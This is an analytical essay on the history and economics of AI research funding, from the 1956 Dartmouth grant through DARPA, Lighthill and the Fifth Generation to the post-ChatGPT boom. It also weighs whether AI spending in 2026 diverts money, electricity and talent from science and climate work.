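The same money could have done more for neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained the image-recognition network that set off the present boom. The training took less than a week on two gaming graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each. They also needed ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had built on a modest budget. With $25 million, a funder could have supported a dozen such groups for several years and might have brought the result forward by a year or so. But few funders would have chosen them. None of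 the specific methods in the AGI-09 survey had strong support from more than a few respondents, so a funder who followed expert opinion would have divided the money among many methods.

China's Tianhe-1A, the world's fastest supercomputer in late 2010, cost $88 million to build and about $20 million a year to run. A funder with $1 billion could have built five of these machines and run them for five years. If their graphics chips had worked at 30% of top speed, they would have done about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly six times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

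Nobody in 2010 knew how to use those operations well. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, the methods of 2012 needed some 4,000 times as much computing as those of 2020. Five supercomputers running the older methods would therefore have produced a weak language model, comparable to one trained in 2020 with about one 700th of GPT-3's computing.

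The conference participant's plan would have been a better use of the billion. If the funder had started with many small teams and held back most of the money, the 2012 result would have shown where to spend the rest. Researchers could then have trained larger networks sooner, and more people working on methods might have found something like the transformer before 2017. Gaining a year or two seems plausible, but a much larger gain is unlikely because researchers would still have needed time to build on each other's ideas, and graphics chips were improving mainly to meet demand from people who played video games.

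A funder in 2010 would have had to wait for results and might have got none. But even a one in a hundred chance of bringing strong AI a year sooner is an average gain of 88 hours, about fourteen times what another billion might gain now. Success would also have left less time for safety research, which hardly anyone was doing in 2010.

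## Why funders started, stopped and resumed paying for AI research

In 2010, anyone deciding whether to fund AI research could study half a century of other funders' decisions. Governments had twice funded it generously and then lost enthusiasm. Only some of the funding cuts fit the usual explanation that researchers promised too much and funders ran out of patience.

### From a summer grant to an open-ended budget

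In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer meeting on machine intelligence. Robert Morison, one of the foundation's directors, doubted the idea and pressed McCarthy to invite a wider range of people. The foundation then granted $7,500, roughly $90,000 in today's money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the foundation took the proposal seriously in large part because Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had put his name on it. The meeting took place in 1956 and brought together most of the field's early leaders.

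IBM also encouraged the first researchers but became less enthusiastic around 1960, when an internal report argued against broad support for AI. By then the US Air Force and Navy were paying for most of the work. At MIT, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started their AI project on a verbal promise from the head of a military-funded laboratory, who gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a machine for punching cards.

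Funding grew after the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider. He justified AI research as a key to better systems for commanding military forces, but in practice researchers could largely choose what to work on. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

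The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It awarded the money without formal competitions and did not ask for particular results. Licklider had taught at MIT before he funded a project there for ARPA, and he later returned to run it. Funding research this way would look far too cosy today, but it also produced computer graphics and the network that grew into the internet.

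### Four setbacks in ten years

Machine translation was the first field to lose its funding. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had paid for it since the 1950s, mainly to read Russian documents, and in 1964 they set up a committee to review it. The committee's 1966 report, *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* (National Academies Press), estimated the spending at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12 million to $13 million is more accurate, because much of the military money probably went to computer equipment.

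The committee judged machine translation only as a way to get cheaper or better translations, not as interesting research. By that test it did badly. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in a typical month. The Air Force's machine translations took 109 days to deliver because people had to correct them, while outside translators could take as little as 65.

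US government support largely stopped for about twenty years. The committee had not meant to end all research on language, and its chairman asked the National Science Foundation to fund computational linguistics on a fairly large scale. Hutchins faults its members for ignoring what businesses might want, and for comparing a 1954 demonstration, built for a few chosen sentences, with systems that had to handle unfamiliar text. But he agrees that the translations were poor. Some projects had already ended, including the best-known one, at Georgetown University, which received no funding after 1963.

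The next setback came mostly from outside AI. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" use in specific military work. Its supporters worried about the military's influence on universities. Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, which is too late for the law but roughly when it affected AI.

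In Britain the decision fell to the Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science. Researchers at Edinburgh wanted it to buy them a large American computer. The council was concerned about the cost, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), and in 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for a report. Lighthill was an expert in fluid dynamics and an outsider to AI. In his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), he set out only to describe how the field "appears to a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers. His papers show that he charged £491.40 for 39 days of work.

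Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of automation for industry and of using computers to study the brain. He saw little value in the work meant to join them, which included robots and programs with general intelligence. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a robot can choose among 10 actions at each step, a plan of n steps has 10ⁿ possible versions:

10 steps: 10¹⁰, or 10 billion plans
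13 steps: 10¹³, or 10 trillion plans

A computer a thousand times faster would therefore let the robot search only three steps further ahead.

Several researchers attacked the Lighthill report. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, McCarthy pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work consisted of finding ways round it. Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill was unqualified and had hurried. But some specialists, including the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, broadly agreed with Lighthill's conclusions.

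*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered Lighthill before he began his report. Agar also traces the report's criticisms to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh goes further and describes the report as a commission to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill wrote with satisfaction that the report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". That fits Haigh's reading, though Lighthill may have welcomed the result without having intended it. British AI had no major new programme for about a decade after the report.

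ARPA's speech programme had a deadline and a target, which should have protected its funding. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, went against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee and committed $3 million a year for five years, with another five years to follow, to programs that could understand continuous speech. Roberts wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers persuaded him to accept 1,000 words from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room.

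A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it, but nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems. Some of DARPA's managers concluded that the programme had failed, and DARPA did not fund the second five years. The online encyclopedia article *AI winter* dates the end of funding to 1974 and describes DARPA as feeling duped. The National Research Council's account, in which the programme completed its first five years, is more detailed and more likely to be correct.

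IBM kept working on speech recognition. Two students from the Carnegie Mellon project later founded Dragon Systems, which released a popular dictation program in 1997 based on the statistical approach they had begun there. DARPA resumed funding speech research in 1984, and this time it agreed on the tests with researchers beforehand and repeated them every year.

### Was there a first AI winter?

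Popular histories combine these events into a first "AI winter" from about 1974 to 1980, which Haigh thinks never happened. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. He suspects that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

The National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, although officials asked for more reports and quicker results. But Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, recalled people at DARPA talking of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

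These accounts can be partly reconciled. After Lighthill's report, an American panel asked similar questions and DARPA moved money out of robotics, so SRI, a Californian institute that had invested heavily in robots, suffered more than most. Membership figures measure interest rather than funding, since students can join a society while the field's leading laboratories lose their grants. The argument lacks a year-by-year budget for the 1970s. On the available evidence, "winter" seems too strong for the United States as a whole but fair for Britain.

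### Fear of Japan, and the bust that followed

In 1981 Japan's trade ministry set aside $850 million for a "Fifth Generation" of computers that would hold conversations, translate languages and reason. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, persuaded many Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions. Feigenbaum wanted public money for expert systems, which apply rules that programmers collect by interviewing specialists. He had a stake in the outcome because he had co-founded three companies in the field.

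In 1983 DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing programme, worth $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the Air Force an assistant for pilots, the Army a self-driving vehicle and the Navy a battle management system. Britain committed £350 million to its own computing programme, called Alvey. Total US federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share going to applied work rose from 58% to 69%.

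Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, warned colleagues in 1984 that expectations were dangerously high. He imagined the self-driving vehicle failing, Japan giving up, start-ups collapsing and researchers renaming their projects to hide their connection with AI. Much of this happened within about five years. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. Jack Schwartz, who took over its computing office that year, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply. Japan's project ran for its full ten years on about $400 million, less than half the original budget, and missed most of its goals.

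Private customers were leaving too. The best-known expert system, XCON, worked out which parts the computer maker DEC needed for each order. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, a bargain for DEC but a bad deal for a company with smaller savings. *AI winter* instead spreads the $40 million over six years, in which case maintenance would have used up nearly all of it.

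The federal figures show no sudden collapse in AI funding. Total funding rose from 1987 to 1988, although DARPA's funding for basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million. DARPA's budget for basic research across the information sciences, which covered AI and much else, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

### Patrons who did not need a vote

Neural networks gained little from the boom of the 1980s because most of the money went to rule-based programs. Geoffrey Hinton, one of their leading advocates, moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked relying on military money. A fellowship from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped bring him there. In 2004 CIFAR agreed to fund a neural network programme led by Hinton, at a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

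CIFAR's stated aim was to understand how brains and machines could learn to perceive. The money largely paid for a small group, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, to meet and keep working on neural networks, which most of their colleagues had abandoned. In 2012, eight years after the funding began, Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto produced a breakthrough in image recognition. Few research grants have done so well, though there is no record of how many small programmes for unfashionable ideas failed.

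Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, about $650 million, after Facebook had also shown interest. DeepMind had no product to sell, but it had shown a program that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. Google wanted the researchers and what they might build next. In 2019 alone DeepMind lost £477 million, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion it had lent DeepMind. DARPA's speech researchers had lost their funding over much less, but DeepMind had to satisfy only one wealthy owner.

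In March 2019, OpenAI's leaders decided to create a company controlled by the OpenAI charity, because they had concluded that they needed billions of dollars and that donors would not give that much. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the charity would keep anything beyond that. OpenAI removed this limit in October 2025, in a reorganisation that left the charity with about a quarter of the company.

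ChatGPT, released in November 2022, reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. The model behind it was a modest improvement on models OpenAI had been selling to programmers for most of that year, so investors mainly learned how many people wanted to use the technology. Within months Microsoft, already an investor, had promised OpenAI a reported $10 billion more, and Google had merged its two main AI laboratories. Capital spending by the four largest builders of data centres was about $150 billion in 2023, a fifth of what they plan for 2026.

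### Overpromising, poor results or politics?

Overpromising by AI researchers cannot by itself explain why funders stopped when they did, because researchers made bold claims both when funding was plentiful and when it was scarce. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. ARPA's most generous support began two years later.

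According to Moravec, researchers delivered less than they had promised DARPA, felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, and so promised more. These growing promises made every later review harder to pass and made AI an easy target for a new official with different tastes, such as Schwartz.

Poor results best explain why funding for machine translation ended, since it had to compete with cheap and plentiful human translators. They also explain much of the disappointment with Strategic Computing, although its speech research went well. The dispute over HARPY was as much about the test as about the result. Politics explains the Mansfield Amendment and at least part of the decision to commission Lighthill's report.

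According to Haigh, AI suffered so much from funders' decisions because a few laboratories did most of the research, needed expensive computers, and for decades had no products that might attract other sponsors. When officials in one funding office changed their minds, their decision could therefore look like a judgement on the whole field.

### Why energy research did not become another Apollo

Other expensive projects help show which of these problems were peculiar to AI. In 2009 Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the energy research that followed the 1973 oil embargo. Energy research received $118 billion in 2008 dollars from 1974 to 2008, more than Stine's total for Apollo. From 1975 to 1980 it averaged $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo. But it peaked at only 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the peak share for each of the other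 two.

Stine notes that the atomic bomb and Moon landing projects, unlike energy research, each had a single goal and the government as customer. They also responded to military or Cold War threats, while the threat from expensive oil was mostly economic. President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but funding for energy research fell once oil prices dropped in the 1980s.

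Later history suggests that a threat alone is not enough to increase research funding. Oil prices rose steeply from 2004 to 2008, but research budgets did not rise with them. In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 256 to 172 against a "New Manhattan Project" for energy. The proposal had seven technical goals, from cheaper biofuel to nuclear fusion, which tends to support Stine's point about clarity.

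Funders also tolerate larger cost overruns when they are frightened. The Manhattan Project cost nearly fifteen times its original estimate of about $148 million, and no AI programme before 2000 survived an overrun close to that size.

### The fusion plan that nobody paid for

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976), published by the Energy Research and Development Administration, set out five levels of effort for the US fusion programme, each with a likely date for a demonstration power station.

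| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from fiscal 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Steady research | possibly never | – |
| Moderate growth | about 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going faster was cheaper up to a point, because the programme would pay its staff for fewer years. At maximum speed the saving disappeared, because managers would have to build several kinds of machine at once without waiting to see which worked.

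Supporters of fusion often cite this plan as proof that the technology is late because governments underfunded it. They are right that funding fell short. The aggressive path called for $8.8 billion between fiscal 1978 and 1990, or about $16 billion in 1990 dollars. By 1990 the United States had spent only about $11 billion in 1990 dollars on fusion since the programme began in the 1950s.

The money might not have delivered a reactor. The managers treated physics and engineering results as separate from funding. On the aggressive path, they expected a reactor in 1995 if early experiments went well and in 2005 if the results were poor. If the results were bad enough, they would reassess the programme and set no date. Nobody tried that budget, so we don't know which outcome it would have produced.

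One large machine in the plan did get built, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. It was due to start in mid-1981 and started in December 1982, a modest delay. It produced useful results in the 1990s, but never as much power as it took to heat its fuel. More money might have improved it or paid for a better successor, but the physics was part of the difficulty.

Apollo's engineers mostly worked from established science, so they understood what more money could buy. Fusion researchers had to build each machine to find out whether the next was worth building. AI researchers were in a similar position until about 2020, when scaling relations let developers test a forecast cheaply on smaller models before paying for the full-sized one.

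### Which factors separate the survivors?

The table covers fifteen cases, including NASA's search for extraterrestrial signals. A factor counts only if it was present when the funder decided, and several entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Feared rival | Dated milestone | Saleable results on the way | Committed patron | Organised constituency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paid for** | | | | | |
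| Manhattan Project | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Apollo, to the landing | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| ARPA's AI research, 1960s | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Fifth Generation | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| CIFAR's neural networks | no | no | no | yes | no |
| DeepMind under Google | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| OpenAI, 2019 | yes | no | few | yes | no |
| AI after ChatGPT | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
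| **Cut or starved** | | | | | |
| Machine translation, 1966 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| British AI, 1973 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Speech research, 1976 | no | yes | no | left | no |
| Energy research, 1980s | partly | no | few | left | partly |
| Fusion after 1976 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Strategic Computing, from 1987 | yes | yes | few | left | yes |
| NASA's SETI, 1993 | no | no | no | left | no |

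All of the successes and none of the seven failures had a committed patron, but this is nearly true by definition, since a patron who stops paying no longer looks committed. In four of the failures, an important supporter had left before the money stopped, which is more informative. Roberts left ARPA in 1973, Carter lost the 1980 election, the officials who launched Strategic Computing had left by 1986, and Senator Jake Garn retired shortly before the Senate cancelled SETI. A funder can at least check for this risk in advance by asking who would defend the project if its champion left.

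Among the other factors, having a feared rival best predicts whether a project kept its money. Seven of the eight projects that kept their money had one, compared with two of the seven that did not. If rivals made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. That figure rises to 10% if the oil-exporting countries are counted as a full rival in the energy case. With five factors to choose from, it was also fairly likely that one would appear predictive by luck.

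Milestones with deadlines do not seem to help programmes survive. They gave Apollo a purpose, but critics of the speech programme and Strategic Computing could use them to measure how far those programmes had fallen short. Programmes that survived were only slightly more likely to have organised supporters, and the defence contractors who received much of Strategic Computing's money did not save it.

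Saleable results hardly distinguish the groups either, because so few projects had any. Such results matter far more for the size of the budget. Every government AI programme in the table ran on millions or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Funding reached hundreds of billions only after ChatGPT, when investors could see customers paying.

Fifteen famous cases are a poor sample. Strategic Computing would probably not have existed without the Fifth Generation, so the two are not really independent. Proposals that no funder ever accepted are missing, and some of them surely had a feared rival and a determined champion. The last of the successes, the boom that ChatGPT began, may also be misclassified. It is four years old, about the age of Strategic Computing when DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle.

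## Whether money for AI is taken from other causes

Most of the money spent on AI would not otherwise go to the causes that critics of this spending usually prefer, such as climate work or basic science. Investors pay for data centres because they expect a profit, and if they stopped expecting one, they would probably buy other shares and bonds.

AI could still take resources from other causes less directly. Legislatures can move funds between research programmes, and donors can change their priorities. AI companies can bid up interest rates, electricity prices and salaries for everyone else.

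### Public budgets

The recent fall in rich countries' climate pledges is weak evidence that AI is taking money from other causes, since experts blame war and strained public finances. American science budgets are a better test, because the Trump administration has asked Congress two years in a row to cut several of them by about half while favouring AI.

| Billions of dollars | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027, House committee | 2027, Senate committee |
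|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 3.9 | 8.75 | 3.96 | 7.0 | 8.83 |
| NASA, total | 18.8 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| NASA science | 3.9 | about 7.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| NOAA's research office | 0 | about 0.63 | 0 | about 0.62 | – |

Congress refused nearly all of the cuts for 2026. It gave the NSF 3% less than in 2025 and NASA 2% less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. It also kept the research office of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. The administration had wanted to close the office, which does much of the government's climate research. The administration repeated its request for 2027, and Legis1 reports that the House committee again refused.

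Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budgets. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The two committees disagree most about science. The House bill would cut the NSF by 20% and NASA science by about 18%, while the Senate bill would raise both slightly. The NASA figures come from Smith (2026), *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*.

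The 2027 budget request would add much less to AI than it would cut from the NSF and NASA science, which suggests that most of the money cut would not go to AI. The NSF and NASA science would lose about $8 billion in total. The NSF's AI research would also shrink, from more than $700 million to $655 million, although its share of the agency's budget would double to about 17%. NIST, the government's standards institute, would get $17 million more for AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The only large increase for AI would be $1.2 billion at the Department of Energy, about a seventh of the NSF and NASA science cuts, and it would mainly fund three AI supercomputers.

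The $1.2 billion is also the clearest case of climate money going to AI. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the department would take it from funds Congress had already approved for hydrogen hubs, which are regional projects to make and use hydrogen as a cleaner fuel. The same request would cut the department's biological and environmental research by 54%. Funding for its modelling of the Earth's climate and environment would fall by 76%, and the remaining work would shift towards "harnessing AI".

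Within this one department, AI would gain about as much as older research would lose. The Office of Science would get $1.1 billion less, but the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows the total for all the science offices rising by $116 million, because a new office for AI and quantum computing would get more than the Office of Science loses. However, the White House said it wanted to end climate research, which it grouped with what it calls the "Green New Scam". It would probably have tried to cut that research and the hydrogen hubs even if it had no supercomputers to pay for.

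The Genesis Mission, the federal programme for using AI in science, is harder to judge. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) promised contributions from more than 15 agencies but did not break them down. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the NSF and NASA would provide some of the money, in a year when he expected total federal research funding to fall (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If those agencies cancel other work to pay for it, AI will have crowded out that work. Some agencies may only relabel existing work, since the promised contributions include datasets and laboratories as well as grants. According to AIP, the Defense Department expects to commit more than $1.5 billion, which would be very unlikely to have gone to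 climate science or astronomy.

Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the first Genesis grants but worried about the NSF cut proposed alongside them. "It's not a competition," he told Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Congress can pay for both Genesis and the NSF, but programs are more likely to compete when an agency is dividing up a fixed sum.

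Congress gave the NSF's main research account $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026, so a change in the total can't explain shifts in funding between fields. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compares how the agency divided the money in those two years. Its technology directorate, which backs small businesses and applied research in AI and other fields, gained $283 million, or 46%. The six older directorates lost $860 million, or 16%, although Congress had said that none should lose more than 5%. Geosciences, which includes much climate research, lost 22%.

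But computing, which pays for most of the NSF's academic work on AI, is also one of the six, so the money moved more towards applied technology than towards AI. The technology directorate's gain accounts for only a third of what the older directorates lost.

The NSF also withheld $1.4 billion of the money it received, about a fifth of the research account, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). Widder cites agency staff who suspected that money cut from ordinary grants would go to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative in the technology directorate that Congress had not included in the budget. The two sums are close enough to raise suspicion, but the NSF has not explained the cuts.

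So far, AI has gained much less than the administration wanted to cut from science, and Congress has blocked most of the cuts. Funding has still shifted within agencies, where officials can favour some fields without a vote.

### Borrowing

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and the other large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. Including chipmakers and data-centre operators, the industry is borrowing more than the British government (Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)).

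Those estimates come from the Bank of England, which warned in November that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The Bank mainly feared that trouble in one part of the financial system would spread to others. It was more tentative about whether AI crowds out other investment, writing in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI investment increases the demand for capital, which "may be contributing" to higher real interest rates around the world.

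Higher rates hurt clean energy more than fossil fuels. A wind or solar farm costs a lot to build and little to run, while the owner of a gas plant spends much of the money later, on fuel. The yearly payment on a loan is:

payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the interest rate and n the number of years. Suppose a developer borrows $100 million for 25 years to build a solar farm. At 6% the payment is $7.8 million a year, and at 6.5% it is $8.2 million, or about 5% more. Some projects that would just have paid for themselves at the lower rate would not go ahead.

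AI has probably not raised interest rates by anything like half a percentage point. AI capital spending is about $1 trillion a year, only around 3% of all investment worldwide. The Bank attributed the recent rise in British government borrowing costs mainly to higher energy prices and resilient growth, and also cited heavy borrowing by governments. The Climate Policy Initiative's early estimate is that growth in climate finance roughly halved in 2025. Mild crowding out could cause a slowdown of that size, but changes in American energy policy would explain it at least as well.

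AI companies also help some clean-energy borrowers. A developer with a fifteen-year contract to sell power to Microsoft or Google can borrow more cheaply than one that sells at market prices, and the big technology companies are among the largest corporate buyers of clean power. There is little direct evidence that wind and solar developers as a group pay more to borrow because of AI.

### Electricity, equipment and people

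The effect on electricity is easier to see. PJM, which runs the power grid across 13 US states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to make sure enough power stations will be available. The cost to customers rose from $2.2 billion for 2024–25 to $14.7 billion for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that the 2025–26 cost would have been $9.3 billion lower without existing and planned data centres.

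Elsewhere, new demand has sometimes made electricity cheaper. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that US states where demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price rises than others. The two findings are compatible. Power lines cost much the same however much electricity they carry, so a grid with spare capacity can spread that cost over more customers, while a grid without it has to pay for new power stations. The Berkeley data end in 2024, before much of the current construction.

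Voters have noticed their electricity bills, and in November 2026 they favoured restricting data centres in 45 of 46 local ballot measures, according to a count that Hayhoe (2026) cites in *What's uniting climate's unlikeliest allies?* Expensive electricity also slows climate work by making heat pumps and electric cars less attractive, but it raises the income of anyone who can build a new wind farm.

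Equipment is another bottleneck. In 2025 John Ketchum, the head of the American power company NextEra, said that a new gas plant cost $2,400 per kilowatt, up from $785 in 2022, partly because turbines were scarce. NextEra builds more wind and solar power than any other American company, so he had a reason to stress the rising cost of gas. The shortage has mixed effects on the climate. It favours solar power and batteries where developers can build them quickly, but it makes it harder for poor countries to replace coal with gas. Some American utilities have also delayed closing coal plants so that they can supply data centres.

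AI did not cause the long wait for grid connections, though people often blame it. More than 2,000 gigawatts of proposed American power projects, mostly solar, wind and batteries, were already waiting at the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Data centres now compete with those projects for transformers and engineers who can assess grid connections, so they may well make the wait longer.

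Companies have drawn many AI researchers from universities. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 41% of new North American PhDs in AI went into industry in 2011 and 42% stayed in academic work. By 2022 the shares were 71% and 20%. This is a loss to teaching and public AI research, but most of these people would not have become climate scientists. Climate work is more likely to lose engineers who design power systems, because data-centre builders and electricity companies want the same skills.

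A lack of grants can also leave laboratories understaffed. A researcher at the University of North Carolina told Liu that the computer science department had limited recruitment to three graduate research scholars since 2024 because it was short of funding. In that case AI research itself lost out, and companies' spending on AI did not replace the grants.

### Donations

Donors are more likely than other funders to have moved money from another cause to AI, because some of them compare causes explicitly. But the amounts are too small to have hurt climate work much. ClimateWorks, a US foundation, estimated that donors worldwide gave between $9 billion and $16 billion to cut emissions in 2023. If all of the roughly $550 million that donors spent on AI safety in 2025 had come from climate giving, it would have reduced that giving by at most about 6%.

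Global health competes more directly with AI for money, since some of the same people fund both. Open Philanthropy planned to give charities recommended by GiveWell an average of $100 million a year from 2023 to 2025, down from $350 million in 2022. But its grants for technical AI safety were also falling in those years, so the money did not simply move from global health to AI. The shift is clearer in careers advice. In 2025 the non-profit 80,000 Hours, which helps people choose jobs that do good, said it would concentrate on AGI.

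Some climate donors now pay for AI as a tool. The Bezos Earth Fund, for example, has set aside up to $100 million for AI projects on climate and nature. This leaves less for its other climate work, but whether the result is worse for the climate depends on what the AI projects achieve.

### What AI fortunes may give back

Wealth from AI is also starting to go to charity, and the amounts could eventually exceed whatever AI funding has diverted from it. So far, most of this wealth is still held in shares or has only been pledged.

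*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. The foundation has said it will initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from risks created by AI. Its first large round of grants, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups. Its $1 billion budget for 2026, even if fully spent, is less than 1% of the value of its stake.

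In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. Olson valued the pledge at $100 billion, assuming the company would be worth $2 trillion when it went public. It listed on 19 November at a record $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At that valuation, the pledged shares would be worth about $75 billion. Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own shares.

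Donations from Anthropic's staff are the money closest to being spent. About half of the staff take part in a matching scheme, in which the company added three shares for each one that some early employees gave. The $2.0 billion charge in the company's third-quarter accounts is the value of what Anthropic has agreed to give, and charities may take years to sell the shares and spend the proceeds.

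The fund will be a company owned by Anthropic. US law requires most private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, but that rule does not cover an ordinary company. If Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI Foundation both spent at that rate, they would give roughly $10 billion a year at these valuations, which is more than the NSF's budget. They would have to sell shares to do so, and a fall in AI share prices would shrink both funds at the same time.

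Little of this money is going to climate work. OpenAI's foundation has chosen health and AI. Anthropic mentions helping workers who lose their jobs to AI as one possible use, and has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem. Many of its founders and staff are close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. Its members have usually preferred global health, animal welfare and AI safety to cutting emissions. Medical research and aid to poor countries may therefore gain a great deal from the boom, while climate projects get much less.

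### Whether AI repays the climate

Supporters of AI also answer that it will cut more emissions than it causes. Most of the numbers come from two 2025 studies.

| Billions of tonnes a year, by 2035 | International Energy Agency | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions AI could avoid | 1.4 | 3.2 to 5.4 |
| Emissions from data centres | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Smallest net saving | 0.9 | 1.6 |

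The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *Energy and AI* that existing uses of AI would cut the world's energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035 if industries adopted them widely. These uses include running factories and buildings more efficiently and planning better routes for lorries. But the IEA warns that nothing now under way would ensure such wide adoption. Companies often lack the data and skilled staff, and some savings could disappear if, for instance, cheap self-driving cars led people to travel less by train.

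Nicholas Stern, an economist who led a well-known British review of climate change in 2006, reached the higher figure with colleagues in *Green and intelligent*. They studied three sectors. In electricity, they assumed that AI would help grids get up to 20% more out of wind and solar plants, saving 1.8 billion tonnes a year. In transport, it would save about half a billion tonnes by speeding the spread of shared and electric cars. In food, it would save 0.9 billion to 3.0 billion tonnes by helping companies develop meat and dairy substitutes that more people wanted to buy.

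More than half of the top estimate therefore depends on what people choose to eat. AI may well help a company make a better plant-based burger, but it is much less likely to get billions of people to change their diets within ten years. The estimate for electricity is more believable, since grid operators already use AI to forecast wind and sunshine and have a financial reason to do it well.

The emissions from data centres are much more certain than the savings. The IEA estimated that the electricity data centres used in 2024 caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. It expected 300 million by 2035 in its main projection and 500 million if AI grew much faster. Since it published those figures, the four largest data-centre builders have raised their yearly capital spending by about 80%, so the higher projection deserves more weight than it did. AI also helps oil and gas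 companies find and extract more fuel, and neither projection includes the resulting emissions.

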